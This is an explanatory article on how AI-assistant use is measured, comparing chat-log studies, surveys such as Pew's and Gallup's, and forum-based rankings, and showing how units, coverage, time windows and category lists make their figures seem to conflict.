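# How we know what people use AI assistants for

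## What a claim about AI use counts

In *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI* (2025), Marc Zao-Sanders ranks therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI he found described on public forums. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenAI's records, reports that relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of messages.

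AI assistants are programs that reply in ordinary language to what a person types or says. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best known, and hundreds of millions of people use them every week, mostly in private. Anyone who wants to know what people use them for has to ask users, read what users write about it in public, or obtain chat logs, the stored records of their conversations. Companies, researchers and lawmakers use this evidence to decide which risks to study and which rules to write, so it matters that the evidence seems to conflict.

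Much of the conflict between the forum ranking and the 1.9% comes from differences in what they count. They have different units, cover different people and use different categories, so both can be right.

### Units and denominators

A percentage is one count divided by another, and headlines often leave out the second count, called the denominator. The most common denominators for AI use are people and messages. A share of users is the fraction of people who did something at least once in a stated period, so someone who did it once counts as much as someone who did it every night. A share of messages is the fraction of all the prompts users sent that were of a given kind, so people who send more prompts count for more.

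Suppose a service has 1,000 weekly users. In one week, 100 of them send 200 messages each and the other 900 send 10 each, for a total of 29,000 messages. If 300 users each send 4 messages seeking emotional support that week, they make up 30% of users, and those messages make up 4.1% of the total (1,200 of 29,000). If 500 of the 1,000 users have sought emotional support at some point since they joined, it is also true that 50% have used the service for emotional support.

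The same week can yield yet another figure. If the 300 are all light users, emotional support makes up 4 of every 10 messages that each of them sends. The average share across all 1,000 people, counting the other 700 as zero, is then 12%. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots develops over time, used a similar weighting. It averaged over each user's active days and then over users, so each user's quiet days counted as much as their busy ones.

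If the 100 heavy users now send twice as many messages, all of them about computer code, the total rises to 49,000. Emotional support falls from 4.1% to 2.4% of messages, even though the same 300 people sent the same 1,200 messages about it. A falling share of messages therefore does not prove that people are losing interest in a particular use.

We also can't calculate the share of users from the share of messages. Those 1,200 messages could have come from 6 heavy users who wrote about nothing else, or from all 1,000 users, most of them writing one each. So 4.1% of messages is compatible with anything from 0.6% to 100% of users. The United Nations University overlooked this in *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, which treats the idea that AI is becoming a therapist and companion as a myth, cites the 1.9% of messages, and concludes that most users treat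 ChatGPT as a tool and not a friend. That may be true, but a share of messages can't establish what most users do.

A company that holds the logs can publish both figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a share of weekly users and a share of messages for each of several signs of distress. For emotional attachment to ChatGPT, both figures describe the same behaviour. For suicide, they differ in definition as well as unit, because the figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

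A third possible unit is the conversation, usually defined as everything in one chat thread. But some people open a new thread for every question, and others keep one going for weeks. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a study of ChatGPT and Gemini histories from paid volunteers in the US, split threads of more than ten prompts into "subchats", using the overlap in wording between consecutive prompts to detect a change of topic. So a thread that moves from a recipe to a quarrel with a sister counts as one conversation if it has eight prompts, but may count as two if it has twelve.

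Uses can rank differently depending on whether a study counts people, conversations or messages, because some uses take more back-and-forth than others. The research institute Epoch AI, in *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), suggests this as a possible reason why its own poll and OpenAI's message data rank the same uses differently. Someone who looks up a fact may be done after one message, while someone who wants practical guidance is more likely to ask follow-up questions, which raise the message count but not the number of people.

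AI use can also be measured by volume, in tokens or minutes. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so a pasted contract counts far more than a short plea for help. Token counts can also rise when people's habits stay the same, because models that reason at length before they answer tend to produce longer responses, as Epoch AI points out. Minutes measure time spent in an app, so a slow reader adds more than a fast one.

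The last unit is the distinct kind of use, and the denominator is the number of uses on a list. Zao-Sanders counts this way when he reports how many of his top 100 uses concern writing. A use that a handful of people mentioned counts as much as one that thousands mentioned, so the result shows how varied people's uses are but not how often each occurs.

### Coverage

Coverage means the people, products and conversations that a source includes. Most chat-log studies cover only some plans of one company's product. OpenAI's current data series, *Signals individual data* (2026), draws on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts. It excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and accounts that organisations manage, so OpenAI warns that business and technical uses are probably underrepresented. The 2025 study excluded more. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people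 actually use ChatGPT*, it omitted business and education accounts, traffic from other companies' software, users under 18, logged-out users, deleted and banned accounts, and everyone who had opted out of having their chats used for training.

We can guess how some of these gaps bias a figure. A sample without business accounts, for example, will understate the share of all ChatGPT messages that are about work. The effect of other gaps is harder to guess. People may opt out of training because they discuss private matters or because they are careful with all their data, and we can't tell which from the remaining logs.

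The product people use matters as much as their subscription plan. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers adults who typed to Claude on Free and Pro accounts. Anthropic did not design Claude for companionship and trains it to discourage sexual roleplay. It cautions that services built for roleplay or therapy may show very different patterns. Someone who uses a companion app in the evenings and Claude for spreadsheets would appear in this data only as a spreadsheet user. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of political conversations with chatbots, compares several companies' reports and warns against treating any one collection as generic "AI use".

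Logs also leave out people who don't use the product. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) compares studying AI's health effects with platform data to studying smoking by looking only at people who buy cigarettes. If the invented service's 1,000 users live in a country of 10,000 adults, the 30% of users who sought emotional support from it are 3% of adults. The 3% can't be calculated from the logs alone, because they don't include the number of adults in the country.

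Surveys can reach non-users, but they have coverage problems of their own. Many use online panels, and *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites a warning from the accounting firm KPMG that such panels in emerging economies include too many young, urban and university-educated people. A survey's headline figure can also cover only a narrow group. The one in Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) is a share of employed Americans who had used AI in the past week, so it leaves out retired people, unemployed people and workers who had not used AI that week. It counts those who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The headline describes them as people who "use it for work", which would also fit those who used AI for work but more often for personal tasks.

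### The time window

The share of users who do something at least once rises over a longer window, because every extra week gives people another chance to do it. In the invented service, the weekly figure is 30% and the figure for all time is 50%. The monthly figure must lie between them, near 30% if the same 300 people keep coming back and nearer 50% if others take their place. A share of messages, however, is about the same over a week as over a year if habits are steady, because the number of messages counted and the total number of messages grow at the same rate.

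Survey questions differ in what they count as AI use. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey study of AI and working time, distinguishes between ever having used generative AI, ever having used it for one's job, having used it in the past week, and the time users spend on it per day. Its summary table labels the job-only measure "GenAI user (ever)", so a reader looking for overall use would take the wrong number from it. For Romania, *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* compares surveys that asked about generative AI use in the last three months with others that asked about use of any AI, in any context and at any frequency.

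Logs also cover limited periods. Anthropic's sample of conversations runs from 6 to 18 April 2025, according to *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). Schoolwork rises and falls with the academic year, so thirteen days in August would give a different mix of uses. A monthly series may also be based on less than a month of data. The usage shares in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* are shares of adults active in the seven days before each month begins. Findings also go out of date. The study behind the 1.9% figure ends in July 2025, well over a year ago, and people have had new models and products to use since then.

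### Category lists

Someone has to write a list of uses before anyone can count them. Survey respondents pick from the list themselves, while log studies usually use a classifier, a model that assigns each message or conversation a label from the list.

Some lists allow only one label per item. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbot services, assigns each user message to one of 24 topics. The shares add up to 100%, but a message that asks for help with a cover letter and mentions panic about the interview is counted under only one topic. Anthropic instead told its classifier to select every label that applied, from a list that included counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice and companionship. In Anthropic's example, a user having trouble at work wants advice about a colleague, coaching on how to get ahead, and help with possible burnout. That conversation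 gets three labels, so adding up the shares for each label would count it three times. The total for all emotional use therefore has to come from a separate count.

The wording of a label decides many borderline cases. Under Anthropic's definitions, a request for help writing a comforting message to someone else falls under "other", as does a therapist's request for a case summary. A request to interpret a dream counts as information-seeking. These decisions are reasonable, but another team could reasonably have made the opposite ones and published a higher figure from the same conversations.

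A use's rank also depends on how finely the list divides uses. Suppose writing makes up 30% of messages and emotional support 6%. Writing ranks far ahead if it is a single entry, but if the list splits it into six entries of 5% each, for emails, essays, editing and so on, emotional support ranks above all six. The top use on a long list can therefore have a very small share of messages, which is one reason a ranking and a percentage can seem to disagree when they don't.

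### The kinds of evidence

The sources differ in what they can observe at all.

| Kind of evidence | What it observes | Whom it covers | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Self-report: what people remember and are willing to tell | A sample of some population, often including non-users | The pollsters and researchers who write the questions |
| Collected anecdotes | What people chose to write about their use | People who post in public | Anyone can gather posts; the compiler picks the sites and the labels |
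| Company chat logs | Messages and conversations on the company's own product | Users on the plans the company includes | The company |
| Conversations gathered by outside researchers | The text of conversations | People who agreed to share their chats or made them public | The research group, which may publish the data |
| App, web-traffic and token data | Downloads, visits, minutes or volume of text, rarely the content | Users of the apps, sites or devices measured | App stores, analytics firms, device makers and AI companies |

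Data on apps and traffic misses some use, depending on where it is collected. Epoch AI notes that Similarweb, an analytics firm, records visits to ChatGPT's website but not use of its app. Microsoft's estimates of AI use by country, in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), start from records of Windows desktop computers and tablets that visited AI sites, which leave out anyone who uses an assistant only on a phone.

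Who controls the data matters most for company logs, which provide the best view of what people do on a product but get the fewest outside checks. Zao-Sanders says companies often publish research because it serves their interests, though he adds that this does not invalidate the findings. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," says Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, in MIT Media Lab's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that pools conversations from seven existing datasets whose contributors consented to share them. Outsiders can examine these conversations without asking an AI company for permission. But the coverage is limited, since people who agree to share their chats may not talk to an assistant about the same things as people who refuse.

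## What people say in surveys

Unlike company logs, surveys can include people who have never used an AI assistant. Their accuracy depends on who answers and how well people can describe their own habits.

### Random samples and volunteers

In a probability survey, the pollster picks people at random, so everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on one by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation. Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults from its standing panel from 17 to 23 February 2026. It recruits panel members by picking households at random from the US Postal Service's address list, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and mailing each one a letter and a small reward. Pew asks for the adult with the next birthday, so that the household doesn't simply choose whoever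 is most willing.

Some groups still answer less often than others, and pollsters correct for this by weighting. If young men make up 10% of the population but 5% of respondents, each young man's answer counts double. Pew weights by age, education, race, party and several other characteristics, including how often people use the internet. Internet use matters here because all but 189 of the interviews took place online.

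The margin of error describes how far a result may be from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of n people and a result near 50%, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or 1.4 percentage points for 5,119 people. Pew's stated margin is 1.6 points because weighting makes estimates less precise. Smaller groups have wider margins, such as 4.3 points for the 723 respondents under 30.

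The margin of error doesn't account for people who never reply. Of the panel members Pew contacted for this survey, 87% took part. But only 12% of the people Pew originally approached had answered its recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited joined the panel, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplied together, these rates give a cumulative response rate of 3%. Weighting can correct only for the characteristics Pew weights by. If people who are curious about technology are more likely to stay on the panel than others of the same age, education and internet habits, Pew's figures for AI use will be too high.

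This problem is much worse in a survey open to any volunteer, and a larger sample doesn't help. Suppose 20% of a country's adults use AI daily, and daily users are three times as likely as everyone else to accept an open invitation. They will make up about 43% of respondents, and more responses would only bring the result closer to that figure. Even the title of an invitation can skew a sample. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, under the title "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes". The researchers suspect that this title attracted people who already knew and cared about the technology.

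The largest example is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026). For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview conducted by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries accepted. The formula above would give a margin of about 0.3 points, but it applies only to random samples, and these people had chosen Claude, kept using it and then volunteered to talk about AI. Of those interviewed, 81% said that AI had taken a step towards what they hope for from it, but people who tried AI and gave up are mostly missing from the sample. Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees were active users who already found AI worthwhile, and that the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. The news site The Next Web still applied the results to people in general in its headline, *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually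 want*.

### What Pew found

Pew asked US adults, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" In February 2026, 49% said yes, up from 33% in August 2024.

The two questions differed slightly. In 2024, Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and someone who tried ChatGPT once and never went back should say yes. The same person would probably say no to the new question, so the change may hide some of the growth. But in 2024 Pew put the question only to people who had heard of chatbots and counted the other 28% as non-users, which may have made the earlier figure slightly too low. Neither change seems big enough to explain a rise of 16 points. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), an ABC News article, describes the 49% as people who "have used" chatbots before, but that is the wording of the 2024 question, not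 the new one.

About a quarter of all adults (24%) use chatbots every day, including 12% who use them several times a day and 4% who say they use them "almost constantly". Another 25% use them several times a week or less. Only half of adults use chatbots, so about half of users do so daily. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) wrongly says that about one in four users relies on chatbots daily.

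Use falls with age, though not steadily. The figures for daily use come from Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026), a chart from the same survey.

| Age | Use chatbots | Use them daily |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% |

The share of daily users was 3 points higher among people in their thirties and forties than among people in their twenties. That gap could easily be due to chance, because the margins of error for the two groups are 4.3 and 2.6 points.

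Pew then asked chatbot users whether they ever used one for each of nine purposes.

| Purpose | Share of chatbot users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 86% | 42% |
| Tasks at work (employed people only) | 63% | 38% |
| Fun or entertainment | 51% | 25% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 48% | 24% |
| Medical advice | 42% | 20% |
| Diet and fitness information | 40% | 20% |
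| News | 27% | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 10% |
| Companionship | 8% | 4% |

Every figure in the table is a share of people who ever do something, however rarely.

### "Ever", "at least rarely" and "daily"

The day after Pew finished, the polling company Gallup began a survey of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29, with a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. Gallup also used a randomly recruited panel and reached teenagers through members who were parents. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) gives the question as "In your daily life, how often, if at all, do you use artificial intelligence?" The answers were daily (22%), weekly (29%), monthly (11%), every few months (20%) and never (19%).

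The same survey can be used to report that 81% of young Americans use AI, that half use it at least weekly, or that only about a fifth use it every day. In *No, everyone is not using AI for everything* (2026), Gabriel Weinberg, who blogs as yegg, describes the 81% as using AI "at least rarely" and points to the large number who use it monthly or less. The Walton Family Foundation, which released the survey with the investment firm GSV Ventures, framed the weekly figure in two ways in the same week. Its press release, *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026), presents 51% as a disappointing rise of four points in a year. A shorter piece, *Gen Z Sees AI as Part of Their Future* (2026), cites the same 51% and describes AI as already part of young people's daily life.

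"Stagnates" is also too strong for the data. If the previous year's survey had a similar margin of error, the margin on the change between the two years is about 5 points, so a four-point rise is compatible with no growth or with growth of eight or nine points.

Gallup finds more people under 30 using AI at all than Pew does (81% against 66%) but fewer using it daily (22% against 31%), and both gaps are too large to be chance. The wording of the questions probably explains much of this. Gallup asked about "artificial intelligence", which covers more than chatbots and so raises the number who use it at all. Its phrase "in your daily life" may lead some people to leave out work and school, which lowers the number who use it daily. Pew also offered three answers that amount to daily use and Gallup only one, which may have led more of Pew's respondents to choose a daily answer. The teenagers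 in Gallup's sample are unlikely to explain its lower daily figure, since school pupils reported more weekly use than older respondents.

### Recall

People are poor at estimating how much they use digital media. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 studies that both logged people's use, mostly of phones and social media, and asked them about it. The correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that people's reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in their logged use.

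We can't simply correct for this, because people don't all err in the same direction. In 49 comparisons of average reported use with average logged use, 23 reported averages were too high, 23 were too low and only 3 came within 5% of the logs. Parry and colleagues explain that frequent habits are especially hard to recall when they are part of other activities, because people have trouble remembering each occasion separately. Their review predates ChatGPT, but this description fits well with how someone might use a chatbot for a minute at a time between other tasks.

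Rough frequencies may be easier to remember than amounts of time. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' answers with the app's records. About 60% had reported their time roughly correctly, and nearly all the others had overestimated it. About how often they opened the app, 74% were roughly right. But Parry and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between reports of time and reports of volume. So answers to Pew's yes-or-no question about using chatbots at all are probably more reliable than answers that separate "about once a day" from "several times a week".

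*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) comes close to directly checking what people say about their chatbot use. The researchers surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and asked some of them whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study on the site. Of those asked, 11% said yes. The researchers also had ChatGPT histories and Prolific records from 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They used a classifier to look for chats in which ChatGPT had helped with a study, and found at least one for 68% of these people.

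The two groups differ, since only about 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. But if those weekly users had behaved like the 408, the share among everyone surveyed would have been at least 43% (0.63 × 0.68), almost four times what people reported.

Dishonesty may not explain all of that gap. The 408 people had completed about 1,750 studies each on average, and ChatGPT had helped with 1% of those studies. Someone who pasted in a single question two years ago may have forgotten it, or may not think of it as help. The 68% figure is also sensitive to classifier mistakes, because one wrongly flagged study out of 1,750 is enough to count a person as having used AI.

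### Embarrassment and pride

People also adjust their answers to look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. Sehgal and colleagues looked for it with a list experiment on the roughly 2,000 workers they had not asked directly. Each worker read two short lists of statements and reported only how many on each list were true of them, so nobody had to admit to any particular one. About half of the workers saw the statement about using AI on a study in one list, and the rest saw it in the other. For each list, the average count with that statement minus the average count without it estimates the share of workers it applies to.

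The estimate was 14%, not clearly different from the 11% who admitted it directly. This suggests that shame was not the main problem, though list experiments can be wrong. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of evidence on this bias, warns that common remedies can confuse people or make a question feel more sensitive.

For *Underreporting of AI use*, a study presented in 2026, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas asked 338 university students about their own use of AI and their peers' use, on the theory that people are franker about others. The estimates for peers were about 30 points higher. Kale attributes the gap to shame. But as the public broadcaster KQED points out, the students may have underreported their own use, overestimated everyone else's, or both. A student who hears constant talk about AI cheating could believe it is more common than it is.

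People can also overstate their AI use. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas agreed that whether people understate or overstate their use depends on the setting, and that workers whose employers want them to use AI may exaggerate. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of scientists who program, cautions that some respondents may have overstated how much they checked AI-written code.

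### The list of purposes

Respondents can choose only from the purposes listed, and Pew's nine don't include writing, programming or schoolwork. Someone who uses ChatGPT for a wedding speech has no obvious option to pick, while someone who uses it for reports at the office is counted under "tasks at work". Pew's table therefore doesn't measure how common writing is, even though writing is among the main uses in company logs. Another option, "searching for information", is so broad that it overlaps with the separate entries for medical questions, diet tips and news.

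An open question doesn't give people set categories to choose from, but someone still has to sort the answers afterwards. Anthropic asked people what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, then had Claude assign each person to one main category. "Professional excellence" came first with 19%. Building a business and financial independence were separate categories. A single category for work and money would have had a much larger lead.

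Different lists of categories also make it hard to check survey answers against chat logs, even for the same people. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 300 users and asked them what they mainly used it for. The users named learning and education (71%), daily life and decisions (67%), entertainment and casual conversation (46%) and medical advice (45%). In the histories, the most common topics were health (10.1%) and finance (9.4%).

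The survey and log figures measure different things, so comparing them can't show that people don't know what they use assistants for. The survey figures are the shares of people who named each purpose, while the log figures are how often a classifier found each topic in conversations. When someone reads up on diabetes, for example, the purpose is learning and the topic is health.

### Use that people don't notice

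Some people use AI without thinking of it as AI, or without noticing it. The clearest example is the AI-written summary that search engines now put above their results. Pew asked whether people ever read these summaries, and 60% said yes, 30% said no and 10% weren't sure. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read AI summaries without using a chatbot. The true figure could be higher, because some people who answered "no" or "not sure" may read the summaries without knowing that AI wrote them.

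The same survey shows that answers depend heavily on what people take "AI" to mean. When Pew asked adults how often they interact with artificial intelligence, 51% said at least once a day, more than twice the share who use a chatbot that often. But when it asked which kind of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and only 3% named search engines. A question about "using AI" will therefore miss some use of search summaries. Rewording the question can't fully fix this, because people can't report AI use they haven't noticed.

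### Asking at the moment of use

Researchers can reduce memory errors by asking people about their AI use as it happens. *5 Things We Learned Observing 2,000 Verified AI Users* (Brown, 2026) describes a study by the research company Dscout. From December 2025 to February 2026, Dscout used software to detect 2,000 people as they arrived at the ChatGPT or Gemini website and ask permission to observe their sessions. Most sessions were for learning or work, and creative projects came third.

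Dscout also asked people what they would have used for the same task without AI, and the most common answer was a search engine. It also recorded what these people did in their browsers, and counted 700,000 Google searches alongside 12,500 hours of AI use. They were still searching a great deal, in some cases to check what the AI had told them, so the survey answer alone doesn't show that AI is replacing search.

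This method probably overrepresents heavy users, because someone who visits ChatGPT ten times a day has more chances to be sampled than someone who visits once a month. It samples people on websites, so it misses those who only use the apps, and some people will refuse to be watched just when they have something private to ask. Dscout also sells the software it used, so it has an interest in showing that the method works.

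Other researchers have moved the questions into the chat itself. For *ThoughtTrace* (2026), people noted their thoughts while they chatted with an AI on the researchers' platform, and after each task they described what they had just done. Participants had little time to forget, but people who know that researchers will read every message may not bring the problems they would bring at home. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI showed some ChatGPT users a short pop-up survey and linked their answers to their chat logs, because what people say may reflect how they see themselves more than what they do.

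### What only surveys can show

Despite these errors, we can learn some things about AI use only by asking people, most obviously why some don't use it, since company logs don't cover them. Pew asked the 51% of adults who don't use chatbots why not, and 60% of them gave lack of interest as a major reason. Worries about personal data (54%) and accuracy (45%) came next, while 29% said they didn't know how to use chatbots. Only 20% thought they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year.

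Surveys can also measure people's use of several products. In Pew's survey, 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI, with smaller shares for Grok, Claude and Character.ai. The seven shares add up to 116%, but only 49% of adults use chatbots, so the average chatbot user uses roughly two. Of the people who gave Sehgal and colleagues their ChatGPT histories, 76.5% said they used another AI service more than once a month.

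Interviews can also reveal people's motives. Anthropic says it added interviews to its research because its analysis of chats covered only what happened inside them, not how people felt about the results or what they did with them afterwards. In the interviews, many people began by talking about productivity. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted to get home earlier or spend more time with their families. Their chat logs would contain only requests to draft emails. But the follow-up question invited a deeper answer, and some people may have come up with one because the interviewer seemed to want it.

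## Forum posts, articles and app reviews

People also write about their AI use when no researcher has asked them to, and anyone can collect what they write. Marc Zao-Sanders calls this "social listening". Since 2024 he has used it to compile a yearly list of the top 100 uses of generative AI, which he writes up in Harvard Business Review. Therapy and companionship ranked second in 2024 and first in 2025 and 2026. The lists can't show that most people use AI this way, or that it is the most common use, though many readers took them to mean one or the other.

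### How Zao-Sanders made the lists

Zao-Sanders's company, Filtered, advises employers on training. For the 2024 list, it went through posts on sites such as Reddit and Quora. In *AI Now Report*, Zao-Sanders puts the number of posts in the tens of thousands, while the summary in TravelAI's *How People Are Really Using GenAI* mentions only thousands of comments. Filtered picked out anecdotes about using AI, sorted them into 100 uses and, according to *What Users Do With Generative AI*, ranked the uses by reach and value added.

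The full list, Filtered's *100 Applications of Generative AI* (2024), scores each use for reach and for value added, but something other than these scores must have affected the ranking. "Enhance learning" scored 8 and 5 and came eighth, one place above "personalise learning", which scored 9 and 7. Therapy and companionship scored 9 and 7 and came second, two places above editing text, which scored 9 and 9. Any formula that rewards both scores would have reversed the order of each pair.

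Zao-Sanders describes the next list in Harvard Business Review's *How People Are Really Using Gen AI in 2025* (2025). He searched Reddit, Quora and articles from the previous 12 months for specific uses of AI, read the material himself over several days, and added each relevant post to a tally for its category. He also writes that he rated the top 100 by perceived usefulness and scale of impact, "assessed qualitatively by expert review", but he doesn't explain who the experts were or how he combined their judgement with the tally. So a use could have risen because many people posted about it, because the reviewers thought it mattered, or both.

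The latest list, Harvard Business Review's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026), is much larger. Zao-Sanders and the sociologist Sara Biuk collected nearly 50,000 records dated March 2025 to February 2026, and added LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube to the earlier sources. People and AI models together identified 12,637 use cases, about one for every four records. Even after revising their scripts hundreds of times, Zao-Sanders and Biuk found AI "far from perfect" at judging whether a text described a genuine and meaningful use.

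### What first place means

Zao-Sanders later explained that therapy and companionship made up about 4% of the 2025 data. The category could still rank first because he had divided the data into well over 100 uses.

Therapy and companionship probably had only a small lead. Zao-Sanders and Biuk describe the 2026 dataset as an order of magnitude larger than the earlier ones, which suggests that the 2025 list drew on very roughly 1,300 cases, about 50 of them therapy and companionship. Zao-Sanders also reports that the top 20 categories held more than half of all cases, so the other 19 averaged at least 2.4% each, or about 30 cases. The runner-up had at least that many, so the lead was at most about 20 cases, and one reader's decisions about borderline posts could have changed the order.

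The rankings also depend on how uses are grouped. Zao-Sanders combined therapy with companionship because he thinks both meet a need for emotional connection, but the top 16 of the 2024 list had separate entries for editing text, drafting emails, writing CVs, adjusting the tone of an email and evaluating copy. He also split some emotional uses, with separate entries in the 2025 list for deep conversations (29th) and attempts to talk to the dead (33rd). The 2024 examples of "therapy/companionship" include two that most people wouldn't call therapy: someone used ChatGPT like tarot cards, and someone else had set up a chatty persona for conversations outside work.

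A rank on this list therefore reflects what people posted about and how the compilers sorted and judged it, not the share of users or messages. Bernard Marr's *AI's Shocking Pivot* (2025) nevertheless calls the 2025 list a "survey" and reports that the majority of users want support, organisation and friendship from AI. Mark Carrigan's *The most common use of LLMs in 2025 is therapy/companionship* (2025) advises some caution because the evidence comes from forums and articles, but its title treats the rank as a measure of how common the use is.

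Changes in rank are just as hard to interpret. Generating ideas fell from 1st in 2024 to 47th in 2026, and drafting emails fell from 11th to 42nd. People are unlikely to have stopped doing either. They may no longer think them worth posting about, or the new sources and sorting method may have changed the results. Zao-Sanders and Biuk warn that growth in one use doesn't mean people have given up another.

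In 2025, Zao-Sanders inferred a shift from technical to emotional uses, partly from the fact that "Personal and Professional Support" had become the largest of his six themes. But in the 2024 list that theme also covered CVs and general advice, including a question about how to rig a line for brown trout, so it could have grown without an increase in emotional uses.

### From use to count

A use is counted only if someone posts about it and the compiler finds the post and accepts it as a use. Surprising or moving uses are more likely to pass each step. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work.

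| | Drafting emails | Coping with grief |
|---|---|---|
| People who use AI for it | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Posts about it | 100 | 100 |
| Posts the compiler finds | 20 | 60 |
| Posts the compiler counts | 10 | 48 |

In this example, 20 times as many people use AI for emails as for grief, but the count includes almost five times as many posts about grief as about emails. With real posts, we don't know how many are lost at each step, so we can't calculate the number of people from the count.

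People are probably more tempted to post a dramatic story about ChatGPT than to tell strangers that it tidied up an email, and dramatic stories draw responses. BACP, a British professional body for counsellors, describes a Reddit thread titled "ChatGPT has helped me more than 15 years of therapy" that drew thousands of them. Pseudonyms also help people write about private matters that they might hide from a pollster. This makes forums a good place to find private uses, but it also makes those uses more prominent relative to routine ones.

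Popular threads are easier to find. Zao-Sanders also searched articles, and journalists have good reason to prefer striking uses. The choice of forums also matters. *My Boyfriend is AI*, a study that KQED lists as further reading, examines a Reddit community for people with AI partners, and anyone who searches that community will find plenty of companionship. The records for the 2026 list also date from months when the 2025 ranking was in the news, which may have prompted more people to write about AI therapy.

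A detailed story is easier to identify and count as a use than a passing remark. "I use it for a lot of things" could describe almost anything, though Filtered's 2024 list includes it as an example of "specific search". If reviewers also rate uses by their impact, help after a bereavement will probably score higher than help tidying an email.

### The critics and the reply

In *The Rise of Synthetic Intimacy*, Brian Solis calls the method subjective, writes that he wouldn't view the results as scientific and disputes their accuracy. He still treats therapy's first place as evidence of a big shift in how people relate to AI. He also writes that roughly half of AI interactions span personal and business life. Zao-Sanders had said this about the uses on his 2024 list, which doesn't measure how many interactions each use accounts for.

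In *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, Doug Belshaw objects that Zao-Sanders promises "a rigorous, expert-driven curation of public discourse" but includes no methodology in the report. The Harvard Business Review article outlines one, but nobody could repeat the 2025 study without the search terms, the list of forums, the rules for sorting posts and the tally for each use. Having a second person sort the same posts independently would also have shown how much the results depended on Zao-Sanders's own judgement.

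Belshaw also points out that Reddit's users skew young and male. This could distort the list, but it would explain why therapy ranks first only if young men post about therapy more than other people do.

Responding to the apparent conflict with OpenAI's data, Zao-Sanders accepts that social listening has low volume, depends heavily on its sources and lacks demographic data. He argues that it captures what people feel strongly about, which logs can miss. This is a good reason to read posts, but how strongly people feel about a use doesn't show how often they do it.

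He also argues that the conflict is small because his 4% is close to OpenAI's 1.9%. This is less convincing, since one figure is a share of collected anecdotes and the other a share of messages, and they could be close by coincidence. Programming makes up 8% of his cases, 4.2% of OpenAI's messages and 36% of Anthropic's sample, but these figures alone don't show which differences come from the users and which from the methods.

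Zao-Sanders mainly advises combining posts, surveys and logs, and trusting findings most when different methods agree. For example, he finds that writing and learning are major uses in both his list and the company reports. Such agreement is useful because the sources have different biases. Forum posts favour striking uses, so an ordinary use like writing that still appears throughout his list is probably common. But the sources don't agree on how large these uses are. Learning and education make up 20% of his use cases, while tutoring and teaching make up about 10% of ChatGPT messages.

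His warning about vested interests in company research applies to his own work too, since Filtered offered the full 2024 list in return for readers' contact details.

### App reviews

App store reviews are another large collection of unprompted comments. Reed Rawlings (2025), in *What 415,000 App Store Reviews Tell Us*, used them to test the Harvard Business Review ranking, which didn't match what he saw in his own work. Rawlings is an engineer at Sigma, a software vendor, and he invites readers to explore the results in a Sigma workbook.

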